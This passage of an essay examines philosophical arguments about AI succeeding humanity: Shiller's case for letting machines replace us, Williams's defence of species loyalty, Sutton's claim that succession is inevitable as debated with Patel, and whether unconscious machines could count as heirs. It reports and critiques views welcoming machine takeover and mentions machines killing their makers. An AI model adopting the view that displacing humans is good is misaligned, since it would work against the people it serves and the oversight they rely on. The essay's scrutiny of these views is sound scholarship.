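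The moral premise is that we should greatly improve the lives of future generations when this takes comparatively little sacrifice, even if it changes who those generations are. Shiller defends it by comparison with climate change. Most people think it wrong to enrich ourselves by leaving later generations a ruined planet, even though different policies would have led to different people being born. He sees no good reason to accept a duty not to make the future worse but deny that we have any reason to make it better. He concludes that the "good and decent" course is to let machines succeed us, though he leaves open whether we are obliged to do so and would not forbid anyone to have children.

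He answers three objections. The first is that some imperfection makes life richer, and he replies that designers can include the right amount. The second is that medicine could perfect human beings instead. He replies that this would probably be harder than starting from scratch, and that human bodies would still need a great deal of land and food. The third is that variety is valuable, and he replies that artificial minds could vary far more than human ones.

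His own concession about small communities weakens the argument more than any of these. If 1% of the available resources would support a comfortable human population, keeping that population would leave the artificial beings the other 99%. The argument then supports giving machines most of the universe, but not human extinction.

Shiller regards attachment to our own species as a bias, like favouring one's own race or sex. The philosopher Bernard Williams had defended the attachment in his essay "The Human Prejudice". He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that their part of the universe would be better off without humans, and he thought that people could reasonably take humanity's side. Similarly, parents who save their own child need not claim that the child is better than others. The attachment also differs from racism, which wrongs people who exist. A decision not to build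 successors wrongs nobody, because the successors do not exist yet. Once conscious machines exist, their interests count too, and loyalty to humanity would not justify treating them cruelly.

The same attachment can be a reason to build machine successors. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that our lives have more meaning if human-like lives continue after we die, and that artificial offspring could help provide those lives. His argument applies whether or not humans also continue.

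Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on machines that learn from reward, thinks humans largely cannot choose whether AI or AI-enhanced humans will succeed them. He gave a four-step argument in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel: no single authority runs the world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will then build superintelligence, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He says it is "our choice" whether to regard these successors as our offspring.

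Patel accepted all four steps but did not find them as reassuring as Sutton does. He pointed out that the Nazis were human, and that nobody would want to hand power to a generation of Nazis just because they were fellow humans. He would rather treat AI as parents treat children, making a serious effort to raise it to be honest and unwilling to do harm, but without planning its whole life. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. Patel doubted it, but said that this does not stop parents from giving their children a good education. Sutton then suggested that any change should be voluntary.

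The steps are less secure than either of them suggests. The first would fail if a singleton formed. The cleverest people do not usually run countries, which counts against the fourth, though that step is more convincing for a gap in intelligence as wide as that between humans and other animals. Even a sound argument that succession is inevitable would not show that it is good. Sutton told Patel that outcomes could be bad as well as good, which is more cautious than the "unalloyed good" that NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* reports him predicting. His talk abstract, *The future of AI*, recommends meeting AI with courage and pride.

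According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he also argues that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. This is a strong point if the systems are conscious, but it is as much a reason to delay building them as to let them take over.

### A civilization with nobody in it

Nearly all of these arguments for welcoming successors depend on the successors being conscious. Bostrom sees no fundamental moral difference between a mind that runs on neurons and one that runs on silicon. He fears a society like that of his "Mindless Outsourcers", which he calls "uninhabited" because nobody in it is conscious. Complexity would not make up for the lack of consciousness. Companies and states are very complex, yet people dissolve them without remorse when they no longer benefit anyone, because they assume that such organizations feel nothing beyond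 what their members feel.

Shiller bases his expectation of conscious machines on how we judge animals. We attribute experiences to animals when they behave as we do because of similar processes in their brains. Present AI systems meet only part of this standard. They can describe loneliness fluently, but they learned to write from human text, so they would probably produce such descriptions whether or not they felt anything. Their inner workings resemble a brain's in some respects and differ in many others. As of 2026, researchers have no agreed test for machine consciousness, and Shiller considers it very reasonable to doubt that we could ever know whether a machine is conscious.

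This uncertainty affects any estimate of humanity's chances. Suppose someone gives a 75% chance that humans keep control of their future, a 20% chance that machines replace them, and a 5% chance that nothing intelligent survives. The chance that human civilization continues is then 95% if all the machines count as its successors and 75% if none do. Someone who thinks half the possible machine civilizations would be conscious heirs would estimate 85%.

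Consciousness may not be enough to make machines a continuation of the civilization that built them. Machines that felt joy and pain but had killed their makers and cared for nothing their makers valued would be a new civilization, and it is doubtful that they would continue the old one. Bostrom allows that the end of *Homo sapiens* need not be an existential disaster, but he has in mind successors that carry on what people valued.

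If an unconscious machine civilization counts as extinction, then extinction is no longer the one state that nobody can leave. For as long as the machines kept running, they could build conscious minds or grow human beings from stored DNA, perhaps as an experiment.
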